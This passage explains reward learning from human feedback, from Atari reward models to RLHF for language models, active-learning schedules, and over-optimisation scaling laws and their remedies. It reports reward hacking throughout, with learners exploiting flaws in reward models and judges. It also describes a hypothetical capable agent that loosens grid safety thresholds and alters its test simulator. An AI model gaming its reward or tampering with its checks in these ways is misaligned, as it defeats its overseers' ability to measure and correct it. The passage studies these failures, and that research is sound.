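A beginner at Pong misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so clips of a beginner contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but presumably very little about what winning is worth. The reward model learned to penalize misses reliably. Once the learner stopped missing, it spent its time in long rallies, which no early clip had shown. The reward model had to extrapolate their value, and Leike and colleagues explain that such estimates can be too high. An overestimate would give the learner a strong incentive to keep the rallies going.

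A larger first batch would be of limited help, because it would contain more clips of the same beginner. The comparisons that would correct the mistake involve behaviour the learner develops later, by training on the reward model. With check-ins, a judge would soon compare a clip of the endless rally with one in which somebody wins the point, and the reward model would have to fit the judge's answer. So a stand-in needs new human judgments for as long as its learner keeps changing, even if all its initial judgments were correct.

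Ibarz and colleagues also tested a fixed reward model under more favourable conditions. They took the reward model from the end of a successful run, when it had been trained on thousands of comparisons, including many of skilled play. They froze it and used it to train a new learner from scratch. The new learner did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its actual score collapsed while its predicted reward rose. It had found loopholes in the reward model that the first learner had either never met or lost when a check-in exposed them.

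In that study, the learner persistently exploited the reward model only when feedback had stopped. With human judges, new comparisons arrived about every six hours, which was frequent enough to prevent this in Atari games. A learner that improves faster, or has more ways to go wrong, could run into the problem sooner.

### From game clips to chatbots

Developers now use the same method to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces this to work in 2019 that already used reward models much as developers use them today. Researchers applied the method to summarising text and then to following instructions in general. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the standard version. OpenAI first trained a language model on examples of good answers, then fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the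 language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. It trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

The learner's task became simpler in one respect, because a chatbot's whole answer usually counts as one action with one score, whereas each action in a game changes what happens next. Unlike the learners of 2017, which began with random behaviour, a language model can already write before it receives any human feedback. Developers try to preserve that ability by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it would have given originally. This also keeps the learner nearer to the behaviour its judges have seen, so a fixed reward model is less risky than it was in Pong.

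By 2026, human feedback was one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert describes it as the stage that mostly governs style and other qualities that are hard to measure. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer is right or the code runs. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with such checks and added reward models for general preferences in the last stage. For several 2026 models, developers train separate specialists and then merge their skills into one model. Some developers also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference comparisons, using a 2023 method called direct preference optimisation. A program can check almost nothing that a caregiver judges, so rewards learned from human feedback remain the relevant kind for raising a machine.

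*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) returned to the question raised by Pong, comparing different schedules for training a nine-billion-parameter language model. On the offline schedule, every comparison used answers from the starting model, and the reward model was complete before the language model began to change. On the online schedule, both models changed a little after every 64 comparisons, so the reward model always learned from recent answers. The best online version, which also chose its comparisons carefully, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline version with 200,000.

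A larger reward model, trained earlier on real human feedback, replaced human judges throughout that experiment. It made the choices using the same Bradley-Terry formula as in 2017, and it also graded the final answers. The tenfold saving therefore comes from a simulated judge that, unlike contractors or parents, was always available and had one fixed set of preferences.

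## Choosing what to ask people and when

In active learning, a program chooses which examples people judge and tries to pick those whose answers will improve the model most. The dog owner with the treat dispenser, for example, has a week of video and an hour on Sunday to judge it. If the software draws clips at random, the owner may spend much of that hour on easy pairs, such as a dog asleep on its mat against a dog with its paws on the table. The owner's answers would match the reward model's predictions and barely change the model.

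### Asking where the predictors disagree

Christiano and colleagues used the differences between their three reward predictors to choose which pairs of clips to show people. For every pair shown, the program drew about ten candidate pairs from the learner's behaviour. Each predictor estimated which clip the person would prefer, and the program kept the pairs on which the three estimates had the highest variance.

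Suppose the predictors give 90%, 50% and 10% as the chance that the owner prefers the first clip. Their average is 50% and their variance is high, so the pair goes to the owner. If all three give 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The clips may be equally good, in which case another answer would teach the model little. If all three give 95%, the variance is zero again and the owner never sees the pair.

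The researchers found that this rule led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. They called it a crude approximation. Ideally they would have chosen questions by the expected value of information, or how much the answer was likely to help. Disagreement measures only how unsure the predictors are. Three networks may disagree most about a bizarre tumble that the learner is about to stop producing anyway, so a person's verdict on it would be wasted.

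### Spacing the questions over a run

After an opening batch of comparisons on random behaviour, Christiano and colleagues also asked questions less often as training went on. For the robots, the rate was proportional to 2 / (2 + *T*), where *T* is the number of frames so far, in millions, so it halved by 2 million frames and fell to a quarter by 6 million. The early questions give the learner a reasonable reward model to start from, and the later ones keep that model up to date. With real contractors, the researchers could follow the schedule only approximately.

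Under this formula, people make the same number of comparisons during the first 2 million frames, the next 4 million, and the 8 million after that. Once training is well under way, each doubling of the learner's experience requires about the same number of comparisons, so a thousandfold increase requires only about ten times as many as a single doubling. People could probably keep up with a learner that never stops, provided new kinds of behaviour appear as slowly as the schedule assumes. But a schedule fixed in advance can't request comparisons faster when the learner suddenly discovers a new behaviour.

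### Inside the tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an online method, which updates both models after every small batch of comparisons, and a periodic one. In the periodic method, they retrained both models from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data collected so far, and then collected the next comparisons on answers from the improved model. This worked better than collecting all the comparisons at the start. Shorter cycles work better still, but they take more computation because each one requires retraining both models. The online method avoids this retraining by making small, continual updates.

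The method needs to measure its own uncertainty to choose which questions to ask. Training a hundred separate reward models with nine billion parameters each would take a lot of compute, so the method instead uses one large network with a hundred small branches at the end and measures how much their scores disagree. Each branch combines two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the comparisons. The trained network can compensate for the random one where there are many comparisons, so the branches give similar scores there, but their scores still differ where comparisons are scarce. The branches add less than 5% to the model's size.

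For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers, which make 120 pairs. The program picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the hundred branches. One prompt was a request to classify the sentiment of a remark about the water in food as positive or negative. The predicted outcome varied most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral". It varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those two would give almost no information about what the judge wants.

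Finally, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. Earlier methods that updated continually would improve for a while and then collapse. Training more slowly or returning to an earlier version of the model limited the damage but reduced performance. Adding the nudge prevented the collapse. Without it, an answer's signal is *p* − ½, where *p* is the reward model's probability that the judge would prefer that answer to the other one, and training changes the answer's probability in proportion to the signal. If *p* is 0.7 for the better answer, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of 0.01 would make them +0.21 and −0.19. They would no longer cancel out, so training would slightly favour the answers the model already gives, which may be why it stays stable.

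The reward model also improved results. When the researchers instead updated the language model directly from the comparisons, their best result was somewhat better than offline training but well below their result with a reward model.

Together, these parts produced the tenfold saving. The paper's larger claim, that 1 million comparisons would match 1 billion collected offline, is an extrapolation. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, so the two figures lie 5 times and 5,000 times beyond that. They fitted the curve

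win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

to each method, where *n* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are constants, and then read off values far to the right. The projected saving depends heavily on the ratio of the two methods' values of *b*. Taken as exact, the measured tenfold saving and the projected thousandfold one imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million comparisons would match about 230 million, and the saving would be 230-fold.

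Asghari and colleagues replaced human judges with a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. They wanted the simulator's preferences to be more complex than anything the small models could represent, which they hoped would make the results more likely to carry over to people. But the tenfold saving does not count the human judgments used to make the simulator. A family that wanted a stand-in for its own way of raising a child would not already have such a simulator.

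Testing with a simulator may also make this way of choosing questions look better than it is. The simulator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and it never misreads a long answer, whereas people may find the pairs that most divide a reward model unusually hard to judge. The same simulator graded the final answers, so any habit that exploited a flaw in it would have counted as an improvement. It is not yet known how much of the saving would remain with human judges.

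### What makes a question worth asking

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that the width of a confidence interval is the wrong basis for choosing questions when the aim is to learn which option people prefer. A confidence interval is the range that probably contains the true difference between two scores, and statisticians often choose questions by its width. Suppose the estimated difference for one pair is 3, give or take 2. The range runs from 1 to 5, so people almost certainly prefer the first option, even though the size of the difference is uncertain. For another pair, the estimate is 0.1, give or take 0.4. That range, from −0.3 to 0.5, is much narrower, but it includes zero, so either option could be the better one.

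Zhao and Jun's greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the "give or take" figure minus the size of the estimate. This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the second, so the rule asks the judge about the second. This can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. By Zhao and Jun's analysis, ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing by width takes about 10,000 answers, while choosing by remaining uncertainty takes about 200. They also report better efficiency than earlier methods on real preference datasets.

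However, this rule selects near-ties, which take many answers to settle. With a true difference of 0.1, people choose the better option only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 answers to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the difference. Zhao and Jun need those answers because their goal is to put every pair in the right order. A caregiver's time would usually be more useful elsewhere than in deciding between two almost equally good acts.

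Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, judge a question by whether a good policy would need the answer. Their method, SURE, starts with a large recording of behaviour without rewards and can request the reward for a small number of recorded moments. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Part of the limit depends only on the recording, so no choice of questions can reduce it. The rest depends only on how uncertain the reward model is in situations that the best policy would visit.

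Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, SURE uses the current one as a guide. It picks the recorded moments that the current policy rates most highly, then estimates how strongly each unlabelled moment leads towards them. It multiplies this reachability by *u* / (1 + *u*), where *u* is the squared uncertainty of the reward model. A very uncertain moment with *u* = 1 and a reachability of 0.001 scores 0.0005. A less uncertain one with *u* = 0.25 and a reachability of 0.01 scores 0.002, so it goes first. Because the current policy's ratings may be wrong, SURE also gives some weight to whatever is common in the recording.

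Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the recorded situations needed a label before the learner reached 95% of the performance it would have with all of them labelled:

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

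In the large maze, choosing by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random. This supports one explanation for the mixed results of 2017, that much of a reward model's uncertainty is irrelevant to doing well. Choosing by reachability alone fails for a different reason. It relies on the current reward model to identify good places, so when existing labels are bunched in one area, it keeps returning there.

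In these experiments, the simulated tasks supplied all the labels, which were numerical rewards for single moments rather than human comparisons. The recording is also fixed, so SURE can't get labels for behaviour that appears only once the learner improves, such as the endless rallies in Pong.

Asghari and colleagues ask one question about every prompt, even if the reward model could have predicted the reply to any question about it. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, first decide whether a prompt needs a question. The language model writes twenty answers to each prompt, and each of twenty reward-model branches scores one of them highest. Disagreement is zero if all twenty branches favour the same answer and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. In each batch of 128 prompts, the program finds the threshold that best separates high disagreement from low and sends the prompts above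 it to the judge. For each prompt below it, the ensemble of branches itself labels the pair of answers on which its average prediction is most one-sided.

In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) had already replaced 30% to 50% of the human input with the predictions of a model fitted to early preferences. Their method drew pairs at random, without checking the model's confidence in its predictions. AERO adds that check and two other precautions. It drops pairs that a typical branch rates between 29% and 71%, which avoids the near-ties that Zhao and Jun's rule would select. It also uses the ensemble's own labels to train only the language model, because a reward model trained on its own predictions would gradually drift away from the judge.

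Across three runs with a small Llama model, AERO used 81,800 judgments, while a method that asked about every prompt used 192,000. AERO also won more often for the same number of judgments. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random, the results were worse, so which prompts were chosen mattered as well as how many. In a separate test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, AERO clearly beat its closest rival on one of three language models and roughly tied on the other two, with 30% to 40% fewer judgments. AERO needed more than twice the computing time of the simplest method, but this is worthwhile when human feedback is the scarce resource.

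Disagreement within the ensemble did not fade during training. It averaged 0.44 early on, 0.51 in the middle and 0.49 near the end. It persists partly by design, because a penalty keeps each branch near its own random starting point. Even so, these figures give little support to a schedule that assumes steadily fewer questions will be needed. AERO varies the number of questions with each batch, and the share of prompts selected for the judge ranged from 19% to 66%.

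### Errors that raise no question

AERO saves judgments only by accepting the ensemble's label when its members agree. In a separate run, Singhal and colleagues checked these labels by asking the judge about every pair the ensemble had labelled, which AERO would not normally do. The ensemble's label matched the judge's on 4,876 of 6,381 pairs (76.4%), so nearly a quarter of the labels were wrong. The judge was another reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, so careless or inconsistent judgments can't explain the mismatches.

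Some of these errors were made with only moderate confidence. The filter accepts predictions even when the model's confidence is just above 71%, and a model that is 75% sure should be wrong a quarter of the time. The language model also improved despite the bad labels. But the routing rule treats all these cases as settled, and nobody would have seen the mistakes without the special check.

A stand-in can also be almost certain and wrong. Suppose the kitchen lamp happened to be on in every clip the dog owner approved. All the predictors might learn that a lit lamp means good behaviour. When the dog later steals a chicken under the lamp, they all give a high score. The variance between their scores is low, so the owner never sees the clip. The dispenser releases a treat, and does so again for each later theft under the lamp.

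The more elaborate methods also have this problem. The hundred branches in the Google DeepMind system all take the same summary of an answer from one shared network. If that summary leaves out the difference between two answers, each branch gives both answers the same score. Zhao and Jun's guarantees assume that some setting of the model's parameters describes the judge's preferences correctly. If none does, an interval can lie entirely on the wrong side of zero. In SURE's mathematical version, uncertainty depends on which kinds of moment already have labels, not on how well the predictions matched those labels. A surprising label therefore changes the predicted reward but doesn't increase the uncertainty of similar predictions.

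Using part of the human feedback budget for random questions would help, because some would cover cases where the stand-in is already confident. Asking 100 random questions would be enough to estimate an error rate like AERO's to within about 8 percentage points. Rare errors are harder to catch. If the stand-in is confidently wrong in 1% of cases, 100 random questions have a 37% chance of missing all of them, and the missed cases could be the most harmful.

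Parents react to what a child does without waiting to be asked. TAMER, the early system with approval and disapproval keys, partly preserved this, because the trainer could press a key at any moment to correct an action that the model had rated highly. But the trainer had to be watching, and a learner running at 50 times human speed would repeat its mistake many times before anyone could press a key.

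## What goes wrong between check-ins

Between check-ins, the reward model stays the same while the learner changes. Just after a check-in, the learner behaves much as it did in the clips people judged, so most of its scores are accurate. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward model overestimates it, since the score is the learner's only feedback.

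The learner soon makes the improvements that people's comparisons covered well, and further gains have to come from less familiar behaviour. The comparisons do little to constrain the model's scores for that behaviour, so some are far too high, and a learner searching for high scores will tend to find them. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse by the caregiver's own standard. Training beyond that point is over-optimisation, and the endless Pong rallies were an early case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

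### Why a small average error isn't enough

An engineer could test the reward model on a fresh sample of the learner's behaviour before training against it, but even a good result may give no protection.

Suppose the dog with the treat dispenser lies quietly on its mat on half of all evenings and begs on nearly all the others. On one evening in a thousand, it lies on the mat and chews the table leg. The reward model has learned that staying on the mat is good, so it may reward the chewing too, since the dog hardly leaves the mat while doing it.

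| Behaviour | Share of evenings at first | Value to the owner | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies quietly | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Begs | 49.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chews the table leg | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The model's average error is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test on 100 random evenings has a 90% chance of including no chewing, in which case the model looks perfect. Yet the policy it scores highest is to chew the table leg every evening, which is worth nothing to the owner, while the untrained dog's behaviour was worth 0.5 on average. If the untrained dog had chewed on only one evening in a million, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the highest-scoring policy would be the same.

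Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general limit of this kind for language models. It depends on coverage, a number that is high when the starting model rarely does what a good policy would do. If the good policy always gives one particular answer, its coverage number is 1 divided by the starting model's probability of giving that answer. For any method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model, there are cases in which the method falls short of the good policy by at least

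¼ × √(coverage number × mean squared error)

If the starting model gives the good answer once in 10,000 tries and the mean squared error is 0.0001, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because a rare answer with a high score may be a real discovery or a mistake like the chewed table leg, and the average error can be equally small in both cases. A method does badly if it trusts such answers when they are mistakes or rejects them when they are discoveries.

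### Measuring how far the learner has moved

Researchers usually measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each thing the learner might do, they divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by how often the learner now does that thing:

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

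Here *p* is the new policy and *p*₀ the starting one. If the dog switches to lying quietly every evening, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. If it switches to chewing every evening, the divergence is ln(1/0.001), or 6.9, because chewing was rare at first. The divergence measures how much the policy has changed, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. It is zero for an unchanged policy and infinite for one that ever does something the starting one never would.

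Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, *d*, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. The two changes in the dog's habits have *d* values of 0.83 and 2.6.

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write *n* answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which requires no retraining. The KL divergence is then ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d*, its square root, is 1.4 for the best of 16 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much farther because each update builds on the last.

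### The rise and fall of the true reward

Tracing over-optimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model made 100,000 comparisons between answers. The researchers kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used the smaller models either to select from a language model's answers or to train the language model.

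The true reward rose at first and then fell. When a program picked the best of *n* answers, the gain over the starting policy followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Under reinforcement learning, it followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The constant *a* reflects how quickly the learner improves at first, and *b* how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

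With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the best-of-*n* formula gives these values:

| *d* | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = 5. At *d* = 10, all the gains have gone, and beyond that the learner is worse than when it started. The smaller reward model's own score keeps climbing throughout, so it gives no sign of the turn. (These constants only make the arithmetic easy. Reaching *d* = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers, while Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall without going past 60,000.)

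Random errors in the scores explain only part of this pattern. If each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread as the true reward, an extra point of score would bring half a point of true reward on average. True reward would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to behaviour outside the range of the comparisons. For example, longer answers may always be better within that range, so the reward model learns to favour length. The learner may then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

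Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. In the illustrative case, halving *b* to 0.05 moves the peak from *d* = 5 to *d* = 10 and doubles its height to 5. A larger learner did not over-optimise faster, at least at the two sizes tested. The 6-billion-parameter learner gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

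More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, although 700 had been enough for a simulated robot. Using four times as many fresh comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not help.

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the largest possible gain is proportional to

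√min(KL, ln(1 + 2*pM*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving farther can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. In the most favourable case, with *p* = 1, a thousand comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6 and a million support about 14.5. A thousand times as much human work therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 38%.

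Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57%. The theory assumes that people choose what to compare without knowing which answers are good. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work the case where earlier results guide later questions, as they do at check-ins.

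Both studies probably understate the problem for human caregivers, who are less consistent than a large model. Gao and colleagues noted that their curves also omit the gap between what people choose and what they want. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

Over-optimisation also happens in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4 to judge the results, that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

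### What check-ins repair

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of updating the reward model during training. If the learner covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage and the same *a* and *b* throughout, the final gain in true reward is *b* × *d* × ln *k* larger than with a single reward model. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 4, a single reward model yields a gain of 1.2, while four in succession yield 4. Each further doubling of *k* adds another 1.4, but Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

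*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this idea in four rounds of comparison and training. In each round, a model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human and judged the learner's latest answers to 1,000 instructions. The learner had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

After one round, the true reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, learners that restarted from the original policy each time kept a positive true reward even at such high divergence. The reward model's scores also came closer to the true ones with each round, but progress slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

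The best design trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Using only the latest comparisons worked less well. A sample from all rounds, the same size as one round's data, was only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, which suggests that pooling helps mostly by supplying more data. These results cast doubt on discarding older comparisons, as the Atari experiments of 2017 did. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no clear advantage over using the newest one, although methods that combined them did better when the models were larger.

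The learner's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Learners that continued from their latest policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds, partly because their answers had become less varied, which left them little to explore. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a blend of the old and new policies. Those learners improved steadily on average, but the most over-optimised runs never recovered.

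Developers can easily restart a chatbot from a saved copy of the original model, but a brain-like machine raised through years of experience would lose that experience at every restart. The developers could keep the improved stand-in, but they would have to raise a new learner with it. If they keep the old learner instead, the update may come too late to undo habits that the previous stand-in rewarded.

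### What each remedy costs

Developers often limit over-optimisation with the KL penalty, which subtracts *β* times the KL divergence from the reward. The constant *β* sets how strongly the penalty holds the learner back. If training reaches its optimum, each behaviour's original probability is multiplied by exp(score/*β*), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Applied to the dog, this gives:

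| Policy | Lies quietly | Begs | Chews the table leg | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| *β* = 0.2 | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.77 |
| *β* = 0.02 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.02 |

With the stronger penalty, the dog learns good manners even though the stand-in is flawed, because it chewed so rarely at the start that even a perfect score for chewing couldn't make it common. A stand-in with a small average error can therefore be good enough if the learner's behavior stays close to how it started. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for language models under a KL penalty.

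The stronger penalty that prevents bad habits also prevents the model from learning useful behaviour it rarely shows. Suppose the rare behaviour is fetching house keys the owner has dropped, which the owner values at 1 and the stand-in correctly scores at 1. The penalty still holds it to 0.5% of evenings. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives the general limit for an image generator whose reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise. At the optimum, no image becomes more than e^(1/*β*) times as likely as before. At *β* = 0.2, that is 148 times, so an image the starting model produced once in a million tries remains below 0.015%, and one it could never produce stays impossible.

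In practice, the penalty is less reliable than in the dog's case. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training sooner, with no measurable gain in true reward at a given distance from the starting model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, on language models trained against a learned judge, and all the models exploited the judge in similar ways. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a flawed reward can do without correcting the reward. The paper also notes that some developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty, because moving far from the starting model can improve reasoning.

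Stopping early still requires a check-in, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the learner's actual performance peaks, and somebody has to judge the learner's latest behaviour to notice the decline. Stopping also gives up any real improvements that further training would bring.

Pessimistic ensembles are meant to separate trustworthy scores from doubtful ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores cautiously. Suppose four models give the chewing dog 1 and the fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give the quiet dog 0.8. The average for chewing is 0.84, so a learner trained on averages would still chew. Using the lowest score instead lowers chewing to 0.2. A milder rule subtracts half the variance from the average, giving chewing 0.79, just below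 the quiet dog's 0.8.

Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges. When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, while averaging did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which substantially reduced the final true reward. Ensembles can therefore prevent over-optimisation while restricting the learner less than the penalty alone would.

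Ensembles can't help when every member makes the same mistake. Coste's five models had the same pretraining and differed only in the order of their data and the random starting weights of their final layer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that models with separate pretraining protect better than models that share it, but some failures still affect every member. Treating disagreement with caution also gives a learner less reason to pursue excellent new ideas, because the members are likely to disagree about an idea that nobody has judged, whether it is excellent or bad.

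Huang and colleagues proposed a method that penalises rare answers more heavily than the KL penalty does. On school mathematics problems, picking the best from a growing number of answers first improved accuracy and then reduced it, whereas with the new method accuracy levelled off. They proved that the method has the best possible guarantee in their setting, but the guarantee is weak where the starting model has little coverage of good answers.

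How much of a drawback these limits are depends on how dangerous it would be to remove them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a fixed reward for outcomes becomes more dangerous as the learner becomes more capable. A clumsy program running an electricity grid can do little harm, because its changes would rarely be accepted. A very capable one rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests for blackouts.

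They also prove a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a safe reward must contain. The limit is the information needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome proves unreachable. Suppose a capable agent aiming for any particular outcome would succeed at most once in a million times on average. Suppose also that the safety threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding figure for pursuing an unrelated goal is 0.01. The reward must then contain at least 2.3 million bits, and people would have to make at least that many comparisons to supply them.

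That calculation assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is too pessimistic, since an owner who objects to one chewed table leg will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, but grouping reduces the requirement only if the agent can reach some group more reliably than any single outcome.

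Keeping a capable learner close to its starting policy can avert the catastrophe and still leave it useful, but Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can achieve. They suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences while the learner acts might reduce the risk without that limitation. A fast learner would need frequent human attention for this. At 50 times human speed, weekly check-ins would be nearly a year apart in the learner's time. To make them weekly for the learner, people would have to return about every three hours and twenty minutes, day and night, and each time judge behaviour that neither they nor the stand-in had seen before.

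## Reward models trained on real caregivers' reactions to children

Earlier stand-ins for human feedback learned from people who judged clips and answers deliberately, often for pay. Parents react to their children all day without being asked, and researchers have been recording and transcribing some of those reactions for decades. A reward model trained on these transcripts needs no new human judgments and imitates actual caregivers.

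The transcripts come from CHILDES, the Child Language Data Exchange System, a public collection of conversations between young children and the adults around them. Liu and Fourtassi (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*, drew 2.6 million pairs of turns from it, containing 4.4 million words from children and 11.4 million from adults. The experiments with caregiver-trained reward models have concentrated on grammar. Grammar is a small part of what a caregiver passes on, but people can check whether the learner got it right.

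### Evidence of error in ordinary talk

Linguists have long disputed whether children get usable negative evidence, meaning information that a sentence is grammatically wrong. Hearing what people say doesn't directly tell a child what they would never say. If a child has concluded that English speakers may leave out the subject of a sentence, hearing "I need some milk" doesn't show that "Need some milk" is wrong, because both could be right. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents rarely correct grammar explicitly, which made it harder to explain how children abandon such a rule. One possible answer is that children are born with enough knowledge of grammar to manage without correction.

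Another possibility is that parents indirectly give children evidence of their grammatical mistakes. Fourtassi's 2026 talk, *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". The parent asks for clarification without naming the mistake, and may not have noticed one. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi looked for this pattern in a large set of transcripts in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (2023). Caregivers were more likely to acknowledge grammatical utterances and more likely to ask for clarification of ungrammatical ones. Children's next attempts after such negative feedback were also more grammatical.

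These tendencies are weak evidence about any single sentence. Suppose that 30% of a child's sentences contain an error, and that a parent says "what?" after 10% of those and after 5% of the correct ones. When the parent says "what?", the chance that the sentence contained an error is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.035), or 46%, so it was more likely correct. The parent may have asked because the child mumbled or a passing lorry drowned out the words.

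A reward model fitted to thousands of such reactions can average out much of this noise. Ideally, it would predict a 10% chance that a parent says "what?" after a sentence with errors and a 5% chance after any other sentence. A learner trained to avoid the question would then have a small but steady incentive to speak correctly. Averaging doesn't remove bias, though. If parents also say "what?" more often after long sentences, the learner has an equally steady incentive to keep its sentences short.

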